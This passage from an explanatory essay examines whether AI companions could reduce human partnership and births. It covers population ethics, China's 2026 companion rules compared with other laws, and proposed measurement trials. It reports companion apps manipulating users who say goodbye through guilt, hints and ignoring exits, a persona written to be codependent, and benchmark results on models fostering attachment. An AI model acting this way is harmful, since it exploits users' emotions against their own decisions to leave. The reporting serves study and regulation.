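| The remaining people are somewhat happier, and AI systems feel nothing | Usually worse, because many happy lives are missing | Better |
| The remaining people are somewhat happier, and many AI systems also have good lives | Possibly much better | Better, but only because people are happier |
| The remaining people are lonely or have nobody to care for them | Worse, unless AI systems have good lives | Worse |

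Both views have implications that many people reject. On the total view, contraception is bad in one respect whenever it prevents a happy life, even if the parents did not want a child. The view also implies that an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one, an implication the philosopher Derek Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion". On a simple person-affecting view, it would not be bad in any way if everyone decided to have no children and humanity ended with a contented last generation.

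Even on a person-affecting view, people alive today could lose something if humanity dwindled. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler considers a world where everyone has become infertile but nobody dies early. He argues that many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem less worthwhile if no one would be around to benefit. A slow decline would trouble people less, because they would still have descendants for centuries. But someone who spends her life preserving a language would still have reason to care whether anyone will speak it.

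### Could AI be a good successor?

Some people would not mind if AI eventually replaced humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2023 that we should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. Parents do not usually see it as a tragedy that their children will outlive them. If AI systems had rich lives and carried on the best of human culture, a voluntary handover might be a better end for humanity than most species have.

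This view depends heavily on whether AI systems have experiences. A civilisation of machines that felt nothing might produce impressive science, but on the total view it would contain no wellbeing. Earp and colleagues think current AI systems probably lack conscious experience. A future AI might have it, but a product that is good at pleasing lonely people need not be conscious or have values worth passing on. If companions were conscious, it might also be wrong to create them to please someone. Yudkowsky limits his essay to artificial lovers without feelings because conscious ones would raise separate objections.

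We can use population ethics to judge whether human decline would be good, but whether it is an alignment failure depends on what people want. If people wanted humanity to continue and AI systems led them to give that up, the systems would have failed them, even if a wonderful AI civilisation followed. If people freely endorsed their own decline, it would be aligned with their wishes, though someone who holds the total view could still think they had made a terrible mistake.

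### What would make it a failure?

The most defensible argument combines the concerns about reflective preferences, about companions changing what people want and about choices that add up badly. It does not require that everyone ought to have children, or that an AI relationship is worthless. A voluntary decline would be an alignment failure if these claims were true:

1. Many people wanted a human partner or children before they used AI companions.
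2. Companions caused a large number of them to give up on those aims, or made the aims harder to achieve.
3. Most of the people affected would reject this change if they understood how it had happened, or would prefer that everyone used companions less.

This version would not count against contraception or women's education, which many people endorse after learning their effects. It would count against a novel or a school only if people rejected its influence in the same way. It also allows companions that help people who would otherwise be alone.

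There is already good evidence that many young adults want families. The other two claims are much less certain. The studies of AI companions do not measure effects on marriage or births, and users were not asked whether they would endorse a lasting change in their wish to marry or have children.

Researchers could ask single people what they hope for before they start using a companion, then show them their answers a few years later. Some users would need to stop using the companion for a month or two first, so that it was not still influencing their judgment. If most said they had found a life they preferred, it would be wrong to call the missing births an alignment failure, however small the next generation was. If most wished they had kept looking for a partner, their earlier contentment would not show that the companion had given them what they wanted.

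## What could laws and product design change?

In July 2026 China introduced the broadest national rules on AI companions so far. Several news reports described them as an attempt to raise the birth rate. American state laws on companions deal mainly with suicide, deception and children. Companies make most of the other decisions that affect how attached users become.

### What China's rules require

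The rules cover AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt as long as they don't do this. All 32 articles appear in a translation by a Japanese law firm, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them in English. The main duties are:

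- Companies must not pander to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They also must not make replacing social contact a goal of the service.
- The service must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If someone seems too dependent, it must also remind them that they are talking to an AI.
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and must not prolong the conversation.
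- If a user becomes extremely distressed, the AI must respond calmly and encourage them to seek help. If the user shows clear signs of suicide or faces a serious financial loss, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- Companies must not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service of this kind, and companies must provide a special mode for minors with options such as time limits.

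Adults may still have AI partners, and the rules encourage companies to develop companionship for older people. The fines are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in most cases and 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. The Shanghai company MiniMax had more than 147 million users across its two companion apps in September 2025, according to Business Standard (2026), so for a company like this, an order to close the service would be a much stronger deterrent than a fine.

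An earlier draft was stricter (*China can ban AI boyfriends. It can't make men listen*, 2026). According to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026), the final version lacks two of the draft's requirements: that a human take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm, and that AI systems not imitate an older user's relatives.

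### Did China write the rules to raise the birth rate?

None of the 32 articles mentions births or marriage. When the government published the rules in April, an official at the internet regulator spoke of healthy development, national security and concerns about mental well-being, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Singer and Sheehan trace the draft to China's long campaign against internet and gaming addiction, and to American lawsuits over suicides. The case of a Florida teenager who had grown attached to a Character.AI chatbot often came up in Chinese policy discussions.

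A *Wall Street Journal* report made the link to births prominent in July. ThePrint, an Indian news site, traces the link to that report and to Matt Sheehan, who told the newspaper that regulators worried about relationships with chatbots that "could take them out of the marriage market". Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy closely, but he is an analyst at an American think tank and does not speak for the regulators. *The Guardian*, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese Government Fears AI Might Replace Human Intimacy* (2026), also reported that Beijing sees people staying single as a social problem that AI might worsen. Many people in China suspect the same motive. Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) reports that a 22-year-old designer told the Associated Press that the government bans any virtual app that keeps women too engaged to give birth.

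The closest official statement is in a framework on AI risks that a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes a warning that humanlike AI products can make users emotionally dependent, and a separate warning that AI is upending conventional views on "employment, childbirth, and education". The framework's first version, from 2024, also mentioned views on fertility (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Chinese officials had therefore considered that AI might affect births, but neither passage names companions as a cause. Concern about births is a plausible motive, but it remains an inference by analysts and reporters.

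### What happened in July

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed their companion services, although the rules allowed them to keep serving adults. Fortune describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old woman who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. Other users deleted the apps in protest or tried to recreate their AI partners by uploading old conversations elsewhere. ByteDance directed its users to another of its apps, which lets people create AI characters and stories.

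The rules therefore quickly changed what the largest companies offered. Nobody has yet shown that former users spend more time with other people, and any effect on marriages or births would take years to appear. Because the closures ended many relationships on a known date, for reasons unrelated to users' lives, a survey could compare people who lost a companion that month with similar people whose apps stayed open.

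### How other laws compare

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion is not human. California requires a similar reminder, with a suggestion to take a break, only for users the company knows are minors.

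The European Union's AI Act (2024) restricts manipulation by any AI system, and Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion services to protect children from harmful content.

| Rules | Self-harm | Deception | Children | Dependence | Displacement among adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Step in and contact someone | Disclose that it is an AI | No virtual partners or relatives | Ban on inducing it; reminders | Must not be a goal of the service |
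| California | Crisis procedure | Disclose if users might be misled | Break reminders; limits on sexual content | Only through minors' break reminders | No |
| New York | Crisis procedure | Disclose at the start and every three hours | No separate rules | Only indirectly | No |
| European Union | No specific duty | Disclose unless obvious | Ban on harmful exploitation of age | Only if harmful manipulation causes it | No |
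| Australia | Protect children from harmful content | Not the main aim | Age checks for harmful content | No | No |

California enforces SB 243 partly by letting injured users sue, whereas China relies on inspections and orders from regulators. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps to stop companions from using unpredictable rewards or otherwise encouraging more use. Legislators removed that requirement, which came closer than any other part of the bill to addressing dependence among adults.

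Only China's rules directly address displacement among adults, and they leave a large gap. A company can truthfully say that its goal is entertainment even if its users stop seeing their friends. The separate ban on damaging real relationships applies to companies that pander to users and make them dependent. If a man stays at home just because he enjoys talking to his companion, it is hard to name a rule the company has broken.

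### Why companies keep users talking

Companies usually make money from AI companions through subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, so they have a reason to keep people coming back. Goodbyes are a good place to look for the effects of this incentive, because the user has just said they want to leave.

Julian De Freitas and two colleagues studied how AI companions respond to goodbyes in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They had an AI model pose as a user, chat with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. Some companions made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some hinted at a secret or a photo, and others ignored the goodbye or described holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per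 cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed to improve wellbeing, never used these tactics.

The researchers then tested the tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults, who chatted with an AI and received either a manipulative reply or an ordinary one when they tried to leave. The manipulative replies increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Hints that the user would miss something worked best. People stayed because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Some tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that wanted to keep customers for years might avoid them.

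China's rule on leaving seems to forbid many of these replies, while the California and New York laws do not mention them. The experiments do not show how much a ban would help, because they measured only extra minutes and messages in a single conversation. Someone who leaves a chat ten minutes earlier may spend the time watching television rather than seeing other people.

### Designs that might reduce displacement

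Time limits are the simplest alternative, but China's experience with video games is discouraging. In 2019 it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online play on most days. David Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after the limit and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming fell. Their data did not separate children from adults, so they could have missed a fall among children. The time reminders that China now requires from AI companions are easier to ignore than a limit.

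Designers could also stop companions from claiming to need their users. Instructions for xAI's character Ani that became public in 2025 described her as extremely jealous and in a codependent relationship with the user. Removing such lines would be easy, and the user could still have an affectionate companion. Encouraging users to seek human contact, such as by phoning a friend, would be harder for a company to accept because they would spend less time with the companion.

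Companies can test for some of these behaviours before releasing a model. INTIMA, a benchmark that Hugging Face researchers published in 2025, gives models 368 messages like those from attached users, then records whether each reply strengthens the attachment or maintains a boundary. The models they tested strengthened attachment much more often than they maintained boundaries. OpenAI said in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 had given the desired reply in 97 per cent of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version. These scores measure only what a model writes, so a user might still become attached to a model that passes every test.

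The companies that make general assistants have also written down how their models should treat attached users:

- OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, gained a section in October 2025 about respecting users' real-world ties and not encouraging isolation. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency and care. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, with their instructions as the clearest sign of it in ordinary cases.
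- Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, allows Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the user having other sources of support. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection.

These values can conflict when an adult asks an AI companion to be a devoted girlfriend and nothing else. Following the instruction respects his choice, but suggesting that he see his friends may be better for him in the long run.

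A few trials have tested the designs directly. In Hannah Rose Kirk's four-week trial, friendlier versions had no discernible benefit, which suggests that companies could make companions less warm without much harm to the average user, at least over a month.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2025) tested Flourish, the app that never manipulated users when they said goodbye, in a six-week trial with 486 American students. Students assigned to use it at least twice a week reported feeling less lonely and closer to their community than those who only answered surveys. People connected with the app's maker helped run the trial. It also compared the whole app with no app, so it can't show whether prompts towards human contact made the difference.

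### What restrictions could cost

Rules that limit how long adults can spend with an AI companion override their choices about their own time, so strong evidence of harm is needed to justify them. Rules that bar companions from guilt-tripping users who try to leave are easier to justify, because they help users do what they have already decided.

Privacy is harder to protect because a company has to analyse users' most personal conversations to notice that someone is dependent or suicidal. China's rules also require users to give their age and information such as an emergency contact. A woman who talks to a chatbot about her violent husband could be in danger if he is the contact the company calls. Age checks create a further record of who uses a companion.

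Isolated people have the most to lose when a companion disappears. Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should look for ways to support people who seek comfort from AI. The designer who spoke to the Associated Press had used an AI when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age there, and closing the service would not have helped her make friends.

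Laws could focus on users at greater risk, but only if those users can be identified. The legal paper *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises China's rules for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable, and argues that regulators should also consider mental state. This might get help to a depressed 30-year-old whom age-based rules would miss, but it would also require companies to learn even more about their users' minds.

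Strict rules may also push people towards models that no company supervises. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model and give it a lover's personality, and some ChatGPT users did something similar when they were about to lose GPT-4o. Nobody checks the user's age or can be alerted in an emergency. Whether a rule reduces total harm depends partly on how many users leave regulated services, which nobody knows. Suppose a rule halves harm for the 90 per cent who stay but doubles it for the 10 per cent who leave. Total harm falls to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65 of its former level. If 40 per cent leave, it rises to 1.1 times that level.

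### Would measures to preserve human influence reach companions?

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response to gradual disempowerment. Researchers would measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state. Governments would limit AI's influence, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue to support people. They would strengthen human influence through faster, more representative democratic processes and AI delegates that faithfully promote people's interests. Finally, researchers would study how to keep a society aligned with its members' interests as AI systems take over more of its work.

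Most of these measures would not affect companionship. A law that kept a human minister in charge of the budget would not help a man who had stopped seeing his friends, and a tax on AI revenue might make his companion subscription only slightly more expensive. Measuring AI's influence on culture is the most relevant measure, since it could include how much people talk to AI systems and how much they talk to one another. Kulveit and colleagues also want social norms that support human influence. Such norms might lead people to expect companions to encourage friendships, but companies would still profit from discouraging them.

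These proposals could also matter to companion users because, if people kept control of their institutions, they could change the rules on companions once the effects were clearer.

### What would a regulator need to measure?

China's rules require companies to assess the safety of an AI companion service when it launches and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessments cover user numbers, hours of use, ages, complaints and the handling of emergencies. They don't have to cover how much time users spend with other people, and hours of use don't show whether that use replaced time with people.

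A regulator could ask a company to run a trial with adult volunteers, half of whom would get a version with a firm time limit. Suppose the limit reduced average use from 10 hours a week to 6, and time with other people rose from 12 hours to 13. The rate of displacement would be:

(13 − 12) ÷ (10 − 6) = 0.25

Each hour with the companion would have replaced 15 minutes with other people and 45 minutes of sleep, television or something else. If weekly time with people typically varied by about 10 hours from one person to another, the trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-hour difference. A service with 100,000 monthly users could probably recruit that many.

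The trial would have to measure loneliness separately. If the limit made people lonelier but no more sociable, the companion had mainly been providing relief. If it made them both lonelier and more sociable, the companion had been relieving loneliness while also replacing time with other people, and a regulator would have to weigh the relief against the lost contact. The measurements should continue for several months, because people may miss the time with their companion at first and then adjust.

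Averages could hide a serious effect on people who want a partner, so the regulator would need to track dating among single people separately for several years. It could also introduce the limit first in randomly chosen towns and record whether people there who had never used an AI companion found it easier to meet someone.
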